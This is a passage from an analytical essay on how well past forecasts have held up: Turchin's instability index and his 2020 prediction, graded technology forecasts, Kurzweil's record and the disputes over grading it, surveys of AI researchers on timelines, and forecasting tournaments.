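| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1/w) × urban share × share aged 20–29 | w: a worker's wage divided by economic output per person | Historical wage series, historical statistics, Census Bureau |
| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | (1/ε) × (e/s) | ε: average elite income divided by output per person; e: elites as a share of the population; s: government jobs per person | e and ε calculated from wages |
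| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (Y/G) × (1 − T) | Y/G: national debt divided by yearly output; T: share of people who trust the government | Treasury, Pew Research Center |

When wages grow more slowly than the economy, w falls and the first term in MMP, 1/w, rises. The other two terms represent the idea that discontented people are more likely to rebel if they are young and live in cities.

The money that workers do not receive goes to the elites, who at first become richer. Their success draws more people into the elite, at a rate of

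de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

where μ₀ sets the speed and w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it. Elite numbers therefore keep growing for as long as w is below w₀, even if wages have stopped falling. This delay is the best reason to think that a ten-year forecast might be possible.

In time there are too many elites for the available money and posts, a condition Turchin calls elite overproduction. If λ is the share of the population in the labour force, average elite income is ε = (1 − λw)/e. Putting this into the formula for EMP gives

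EMP = e² / (s(1 − λw))

If wages stay the same, doubling the size of the elite quadruples the pressure, because each member of the elite has half the income and twice as many rivals for each post.

The third part of the index is the state's weakness. Pew asks Americans how much of the time they trust the government in Washington, and Turchin and Korotayev count the answers "some of the time" and "never" as distrust. The index starts in 1958 because the polls began that year.

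Because the index multiplies its three parts, a 50% rise in each makes it 3.4 times as high. The formula gives odd results at the extremes, since a country with no public debt would score zero however poor and angry its people were.

A more serious weakness is that Turchin calculated the number of elites and their incomes from wages, using constants estimated from data, rather than using a yearly count of elites. Wages therefore drive two of the index's three parts, so a rise in the index is not independent evidence that America had too many ambitious graduates.

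### Where the year 2020 came from

Turchin and Korotayev argue that nobody should forecast unrest by counting the years since the last outbreak, because the periods of calm and violence in their theory vary in length. They say a forecaster should measure the pressure for unrest instead. Turchin's index would have fallen if wages had caught up with output or trust had recovered, whereas fixed cycles such as Strauss and Howe's turnings or Leyden's 80-year cycle give the same date whatever happens in the meantime.

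But the 2010 letter also relied on the timing of several cycles that "look set to peak in the years around 2020". The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?* took the letter's main message to be that America and Europe were in a predictable 50-year cycle. *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) later presented the evidence, a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events. The data showed a very long wave and a shorter one, with spikes around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

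Those three spikes are separated by only two intervals, the same number Leyden had. Turchin attributes the lack of a spike around 1820 to unusually good social conditions, and the 50-year rhythm is absent from Chinese history. Robin Hanson wrote in *USA Beware 2020*, on Overcoming Bias, that the evidence "mildly" raised his expectation of trouble around 2020, and that the longer wave pointed to the decades around 2040.

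Turchin and Korotayev left the 50-year cycle out of their assessment, saying that the 2010 forecast was based on the structural model alone. That model predicted rising pressure throughout the decade, without singling out a year. The 2020 date that made Turchin famous seems to have come mostly from counting 50-year cycles, a method he and Korotayev advise against.

### The assessment of 2020

Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast with the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which Arthur Banks started in 1968 at the State University of New York. They counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people against the government or its policies) and riots (violent demonstrations or clashes involving more than 100 people) from 1946 to 2018. They left out the database's other measures, such as purges and revolutions, because these are too rare in rich democracies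 to show a trend.

In the United States, both kinds of event peaked in the late 1960s, stayed rare until 2010 and then became about ten times as frequent. In Britain, the earlier peak came in the early 1980s, and there was the same sharp rise after 2010. The pattern was similar in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast was accurate.

Riots dominated the 1960s peak in American unrest, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. The theory is meant to explain collective violence and the breakdown of states, but most of the new events were lawful protests.

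The European part of the forecast was also based on less modeling. Korotayev and three colleagues published a British version of the model only in 2017, and he and Turchin had no full model for France, Italy or Spain.

### How much the success proves

Turchin specified a place, a decade and a direction, which is more than Cowen did in 2023. He did not specify which events would count or how large the increase would be, so a rise of 20% could have fulfilled his forecast of "growing instability". Turchin and Korotayev chose the database and the two measures after most of the decade had passed. They compared the direction of the trends but did not test whether the index predicted the number of events.

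Unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected more calm. Turchin correctly predicted a reversal, but so would anyone who simply assumed that a very quiet decade would be followed by a less quiet one. If the 2000s were the quietest of the six decades since 1950, and the decades came in random order, the next one would have a six in seven chance of being less quiet.

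Reading Turchin's "likely" as 75% gives a Brier score of 0.06. A forecaster who extended the decline and gave rising unrest a 25% chance would have scored 0.56, and one who used the six-in-seven rule would have scored 0.02. Unrest tends to persist or fade gradually rather than vary randomly from decade to decade, so the forecaster using the rule would have been somewhat lucky. Neither the rule nor Turchin's letter predicted a tenfold increase.

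The forecast was less surprising in early 2010 than the riot counts suggest. American unemployment was close to 10% after the financial crisis, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was already active. The Lexington Institute's article from that year describes a paralysed political system and widespread pessimism.

Better reporting could explain part of the increase. Turchin and Korotayev checked their database against Turchin's own collection and found similar broad trends, but both draw on the New York Times, and the comparison stops in 2010, just before the rise. Better reporting could explain the whole tenfold increase only if an event became ten times as likely to enter the database, for example if the chance rose from 5% to 50%. That is conceivable for a peaceful gathering of 100 people in a small town, now that most people carry a camera, but much less so for riots. If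 the chance only doubled, unrest would still have become five times as common.

The similarity between countries is harder for the theory to explain. Their earlier peaks came at different times, as expected if the timing depended on each country's own wages, elites and finances, but after 2010 all five moved together. This suggests a shared cause, such as the financial crisis, the spread of social media or a change in how the database recorded events. The index leaves out influences from abroad, and Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that modern countries are not fully independent cases.

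Turchin's proposed mechanism did not include a pandemic. He and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020 using data that end in 2018, so the forecast passed their test before Covid could affect the result. In a postscript, they say that nobody could have predicted the pandemic from the theory. They add that epidemics are more common in periods of crisis, and that this one increased the pressure by making many Americans poorer. They treat the killing of George Floyd as the trigger for that summer's protests. This account is reasonable, but because the theory allows for any trigger, the events of 2020 are weaker evidence for it than the less dramatic increase in unrest before them.

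### Objections and replies

The harshest critic, the political scientist Yascha Mounk, accepts in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* that the country has been turbulent but calls the theory too vague to refute. Turchin dates America's unstable periods from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s to the present, which leaves out the riots of the 1960s. Mounk also complains that the meaning of "elite" keeps changing, and quotes Francis Fukuyama's remark that it sometimes means the richest 1%, sometimes the richest 10%, and sometimes any professional with a degree.

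Mounk argues that the claim is false under the broad definition. American households with a bachelor's degree had a median income of $117,600, compared with $80,610 for all households, and only about 5% of recent graduates were unemployed. Graduates were no more likely to be in jobs below their qualifications than 30 years earlier. These figures are strong evidence against a general surplus of graduates, though people can also feel disappointed when they compare themselves with richer friends. Under the narrow definition, there have always been more would-be professors and senators than places.

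Mounk's point that working-class voters, not failed academics, brought Donald Trump to power is less damaging, because Turchin expects both groups to matter. He thinks poor and angry people change little until dissident members of the elite organise them. A better objection, from a critique quoted by Leiter Reports (2023), is that educated professionals have mostly sided with the people above them, although many have lost their independence. Around 1960 most lawyers worked alone or in small firms, whereas 42% now work for one of the 250 largest firms or for another large institution.

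The historian Bret Devereaux criticised the attempt to find support for elite overproduction in the ancient world. Turchin replied in *On Testing Theories in History* that the main test was the United States since 1789. That fairly describes his own recent work, but the 21 studies that he and Korotayev cite in the theory's favour include three on Roman crises.

Another problem is that almost every case on the list is a crisis. Suppose the index had risen before all 20 crises, but also in 40 calm periods. A rising index would then mean only a one in three chance of a crisis. To measure that chance, researchers have to study calm periods as carefully as revolutions. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field Turchin founded, the mathematical study of history, found that only two of 35 works on the theory set out to test it. One was Turchin and Korotayev's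 own assessment.

Scott Alexander wondered whether Turchin had picked statistics because they fit, though he found the data basically accurate when he spot-checked it. Turchin replied in *Why Theory Is Important* that the variables follow from the theory. This is a good answer for the index, whose formula requires wages, debt and trust, but it leaves open which group's wages to use and whom to count as elite.

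The index has no term for ideology. In the 25th-anniversary edition of his book, Goldstone wrote that he had understated the role of ideology in starting revolutions, because people also need a story in which their rulers are evil and change is noble.

### The later 2020s and AI

In their 2020 postscript, Turchin and Korotayev warned that such periods usually last for years, with a median of 10 to 15, and that new triggers would follow until the underlying pressures eased. Turchin's later statements are mostly darker and less exact. *Weekend Listening* (Weiss, 2023) reported that Turchin expected America to reach a "break point" in 2024. *A World That Just Might Work* (2025) reported that he called the result of that year's election "one battle in an ongoing revolutionary war". In *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (June 2025), he described a breakdown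 in its early stages, which is hard to reconcile with cycles that peak around 2020.

Turchin does not claim to know how the crisis will end. *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (Turchin 2025) compares a society approaching a crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley. The valley then opens out and the ball may go almost anywhere, just as the society may end up with anything from peaceful reform to collapse. In August 2026, Turchin agreed in *Human Unpredictability is Overrated* that accurate long-range forecasts of societies are implausible, because small differences at the start can grow into large ones.

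In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* (November 2023), Turchin predicted that generative AI would deliver a "huge destabilizing shock" over roughly a decade. He begins with horses, whose number in America fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as engines replaced them. Horses had no power to resist being replaced, and workers without degrees have had little. People with advanced degrees have the skills and connections to organise, so he thinks replacing them is far more dangerous.

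Turchin worries most about law graduates, because the law is a common route into politics and has produced revolutionaries such as Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. America had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Law graduates' starting salaries cluster at two levels, with about a quarter of graduates near $190,000 and half near $60,000, many of them deep in debt. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

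This argument comes from the theory rather than the model, because the equations make elite numbers grow when workers' wages are low but include nothing to represent a machine that takes over elite jobs. One part of the index is also moving toward less unrest. Turchin agreed with a reader that the number of Americans in their twenties had peaked in the late 2010s, though he considers this a lesser cause.

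Three years into the decade covered by Turchin's forecast, the clearest fall in employment was among young software developers, who are less likely than lawyers to run for office. A fair test of his forecast would follow new law graduates until about 2033 and record how many fail to find legal work, and whether these graduates join radical movements more often than those who find it.

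## How often past forecasts came true when many were graded together

Turchin is known for a single forecast, and a single forecast can come true by luck. Grading many forecasts together gives a success rate, but the rate depends on who picked the forecasts and how strictly they graded them. Researchers have graded sets of technology forecasts going back to the 1960s and, more recently, forecasts about AI.

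### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

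Forecasts about computers and communications came true much more often, about 80% of the time. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave the worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. They agreed about satellite broadcasts, which were easy to verify, but disagreed about vaguer items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

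Muehlhauser accepted Albright's grades but could not say whether 45% was a good result, because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. But Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser considered whether, more charitably, they meant only that most items had a fairly good chance, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the items on the main list should have had more than 83%. Giving each of those 100 forecasts a 90% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for giving each 50%.

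### Success by method and time span

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had published Muehlhauser's review, then paid for a larger study. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts of events at least ten years ahead from 16 reports by organisations such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. A forecast succeeded if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

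Of 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, the researchers could settle 435, and 152 of those (35%) succeeded. The success rate for all 761 could be from 20%, if all the unsettled forecasts failed, to 63%, if they all succeeded.

| Method | Forecasts settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
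| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

These results favour forecasters like Aschenbrenner, who start from a measured trend, over those who ask experts or write scenarios. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND Corporation report of 1964, so the bottom row may reflect that report more than experts in general. Some of the report's forecasts were also odd, such as the prediction that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

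Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time. Her test does not support this for expert judgement. It could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and she took the absence of that result as evidence that the method was better. In the slightly smaller sample used for the test, the experts succeeded 17% of the time. The other four methods in the table clearly beat 21%.

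The success rate hardly varied with time span. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. However, the margin allowed for error grew with the length of the forecast, from a six-year window for a ten-year forecast to an 18-year window for a 30-year one. The similar rates therefore don't show that the distant future is as easy to predict as the next decade.

Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to put events too late as too early. This result covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had taken place. A forecast's error in years cannot be measured until the event happens, so the comparison leaves out many forecasts that put events too early.

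The success rate was 41% for population and 37% for technology, but only 18% for the economy. This is a bad sign for new-era claims, which can usually come true only if the economy changes as well as the technology. Part of the gap may come from the forecasting methods, because more than half of the economic forecasts were based on scenarios.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and later a director of engineering at Google, has probably made more technology predictions with specific dates than anyone else alive. He bases them on his "law of accelerating returns". *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) explains that engineers use the latest technology to create the next one, so progress builds on itself. Each technology follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits, which encourages researchers to find a replacement. In the 1950s, when engineers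 could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors took over, and integrated circuits followed. Kurzweil argues that these S-curves join into one long exponential.

He goes further for computing and says that its performance per dollar has grown "doubly exponentially" since the 1890 American census, meaning that the growth rate has itself grown exponentially. Unlike von Foerster's hyperbola, such a curve never reaches infinity.

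Kurzweil limits the law to information technologies. He says it does not apply to razors, for example, even though they went from one blade to two and then four. But he says medicine has become an information technology since scientists began reading genomes, so he extends the law to health. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, points out that American life expectancy had been rising by only about 0.2 years a year. The rise did not speed up as Kurzweil expected.

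Kurzweil's most famous dates are 2029, for a computer that passes the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human, and 2045, for the singularity. The second date comes from a calculation in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, and 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars of spending in one year would then buy a billion such computers, which together would perform 10³⁵ calculations a second. Ten billion human brains would perform 10²⁶, so that year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all humanity.

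Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ takes 33 doublings, so each would have to take about nine months. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that graphics chips' performance per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years, and at that rate 33 doublings would take more than 80 years. Kurzweil also treats a billion times more computing as a billion times more intelligence, which nobody has shown to be true.

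Kurzweil's 2029 date has held up better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has bet on a much harder test, in which each judge talks to the candidates for two hours, but a pass by 2029 now seems quite possible.

### Why graders disagree about Kurzweil

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong, and combined the first two groups to claim a success rate of 86%. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 102 of them, or 94%, entirely or essentially correct.

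For an independent check, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to grade them. Eighteen people signed up and nine finished, each working through the statements in a different random order, according to his post on the method, *Assessing Kurzweil*. His post on the results, also called *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), reports that a separate group of volunteers, who graded the same statements through another website, was considerably harsher.

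| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Kurzweil's wording explains much of the difference. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and graded this as true because people carried smartphones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their shirts. Most people would not call a phone in a pocket embedded in clothing. He also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. Some armed forces had them in 2009, so the prediction was true only if it meant that such displays would exist, not that people would ordinarily use them.

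Graders must also decide how many predictions a passage contains. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. The passage scores 50% if it counts as two predictions, but a grader who treats it as one would probably call it wrong. A forecaster can raise the overall score by adding safe statements like the one about local roads. Many of the predictions depended on the same trend in computer chips, so they tended to succeed or fail together.

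Luu's 7% is not directly comparable with the other figures because Luu took the predictions from a Wikipedia list cited in an article praising Kurzweil and graded them strictly as written. The volunteers' results are the most useful because the volunteers had no reputation at stake and all graded the same statements. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) even called Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good. That is reasonable for specific ten-year forecasts, but as with Kahn and Wiener, nobody had asked other people in 1999 to judge the same statements.

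Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about the rest. All the volunteers rejected his prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. The prediction they rated most accurate, that a human underclass would persist, required no new technology.

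Some readers think that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, his predictions may be ten years early, or change may take twice as long as he expects. His predictions for 2019 can help distinguish these possibilities, because most should come true by 2029 in the first case and by 2039 in the second. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045, which the same corrections would move to 2055 or 2085.

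The other futurists Luu graded did no better. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon, the best of the group, scored 10%. For comparison, Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge about 50% for nine predictions made in 2004, mostly about the software industry. Luu thinks Yegge scored higher because he knew his field in detail. This is plausible, but Luu chose Yegge because Yegge already seemed to have a good record, and Yegge's predictions were also more modest.

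### Vinge's window

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of a technological singularity in a 1993 essay. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's forecast window closes in 2030, four years from now. The 22 years that have passed without a singularity do little to settle whether one will occur by then. Suppose that "surprised" meant a 5% chance of an earlier date and a 5% chance of a later one, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. Removing the years that have passed leaves about 14% for 2027 to 2030 and 5% for later, so someone who started with Vinge's confidence should still give the next four years a 73% chance. Someone who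 had given the window 40% and later dates 60% should now give those years about 9%. The years without a singularity have not brought the two estimates closer together, so these two people would need other evidence, such as measurements of AI progress, to settle their disagreement.

### Do people predict AI just before they die?

Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, and he has tried hard to live that long. His forecast fits the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict wonderful technologies for the last years of their own lives. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, named the law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed the pattern, and the writer Joel Garreau.

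Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of these 55 (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predicted dates were spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it, about 17% would fall that close by chance. The forecasts therefore give little support to the law, though Kurzweil fits it quite well.

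They found more evidence for another joke, that AI is always about 20 years away. About a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years in the future. A forecaster who gives such a date can gain attention with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. But 20 years may also be a sincere estimate from someone who sees a route to AI with several large obstacles.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper became best known for its mistaken finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that their spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority or another type of argument. Kurzweil appeared in both groups because he only sometimes gave reasons. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

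When Armstrong sorted the people correctly, 54% of the researchers working specifically on human-level AI expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, which partly explains why researchers in that field are more optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala also worried that current predictions resembled 15 that had already failed. But human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed. There were no successful predictions for comparison, so the resemblance could not show that the current ones would fail too.

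### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking hundreds of researchers the same question avoids relying on people who volunteer a prediction. The questions have usually been about "high-level machine intelligence". The table gives the year by which the researchers as a group thought there was a 50% chance it would exist.

| Survey | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
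| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The earliest survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Later surveys set a higher standard. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The later dates forecast in the surveys from 2016 to 2022 may therefore reflect a harder question rather than greater pessimism.

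The date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, in the year that ChatGPT came out. The researchers had evidently not expected progress of that kind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had earlier found a change in the other direction among a small group who first answered in 2016. By late 2019, months before GPT-3, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for this to be statistically significant.

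Researchers also give very different answers to questions that should have similar ones. Since the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some of them have estimated when machines could do every human occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the group's 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Quoting only the first date makes AI researchers sound much more confident than they are.

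The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. They expected translation as good as a fluent amateur's by 2024, which was roughly right.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and answer a range of shorter-term questions. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that were settled first. Both groups badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse.

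| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about one in 32,000, which greatly exaggerates their mistake because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Anyone who failed to expect that improvement would get all four questions wrong.

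The forecasters made the opposite mistake about clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The forecasters underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in industries that have to build expensive plants, which is a reason to treat AI test scores and AI's effects on the physical economy as separate questions.

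Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Mullins had also found that forecasts based on trends were the most accurate. However, simple rules had an advantage in the tournament because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events. The more accurate forecasters did not share a particular view of the risk of human extinction, so we cannot tell from these results whose long-term forecasts to trust.

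The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. METR's figure for November, 27 hours at 50% success, implies roughly five to seven hours at 80% if the usual ratio between the two still holds.

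The same experts are cautious about the longer term. They give an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which the survey defines as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all office work for a reasonable price. If this happens, their median date for it is 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. The experts could still be right about 2050 even if they underestimate progress on software tests, but their record is some reason to expect an earlier date.

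Letting a panel decide the outcome avoids having to define AGI, but can make the answers hard to interpret. In another survey, the institute asked what percentage of its panel would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", and reported the average answer, 23%, as a probability. A respondent might be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

AI systems have become good forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. In a separate contest that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four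 of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

These contests mostly ask about the next few months, so they don't show that AI can forecast a social transition. But AI could help researchers compare forecasting methods. Developers can give a system only the information available before some past date and grade its forecasts immediately. Human experts can't be tested this way because they already know what happened.

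### Which forecasts people remember

Few forecasts are graded together with many others. People mostly hear about predictions that were strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong, and these don't show how accurate forecasters usually are.

A forecaster who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 successes to advertise. The same thing happens when many people make predictions. Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" anticipated the internet remarkably well, describing homes with networked computers that answer almost any question. But magazines of the time printed thousands of science fiction stories, and a reader looking back through them can find a match for almost any later invention.

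Lists of failed forecasts are also selective. People who mock the promise of flying cars leave out the forecasts of satellite television and business computing that came true. Kurzweil complained that one critic had listed three of his accurate predictions and five "false" ones, ignoring over a hundred others. He graded his own predictions much too generously, but he was right that eight selected predictions can't show how accurate all 147 were.

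People who mock failed predictions can also choose examples that favour either side. Critics of futurists quote predictions of hibernation and cities under the sea. Enthusiasts prefer the Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than one that carried ten people, or Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of significant market share. Someone who collects only the first kind will conclude that great changes rarely happen, and someone who collects only the second that sceptics are always wrong.

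A failed prediction may not have been a mistake. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster warns that each of several events has a 10% chance of happening, nine out of ten should not happen.

Sceptics' errors are also harder to count, because people who never predict anything leave no record of failed predictions. Hardly anyone was mocked for failing in 1980 to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union, which changed the world more than most of the events that futurists got wrong. A success rate based only on the predictions people made doesn't count the events they failed to predict.

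Even a perfect record can depend on which questions someone chooses to answer. By 2020 the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. Betting this way takes good judgement, but it would rarely lead him to predict a large change before it was obvious. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

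How strongly a famous success suggests skill therefore depends on how many people were trying. Suppose a forecaster with no special skill has a 5% chance of writing a scenario as accurate as Kokotajlo's of 2021. If 100 such forecasters had published scenarios, at least one would almost certainly have been that accurate by luck. If only three had, the chance would be 14%. Very few people wrote detailed year-by-year forecasts of AI in 2021, so luck is a weaker explanation for his record than for a correct prediction picked from thousands of essays and interviews.
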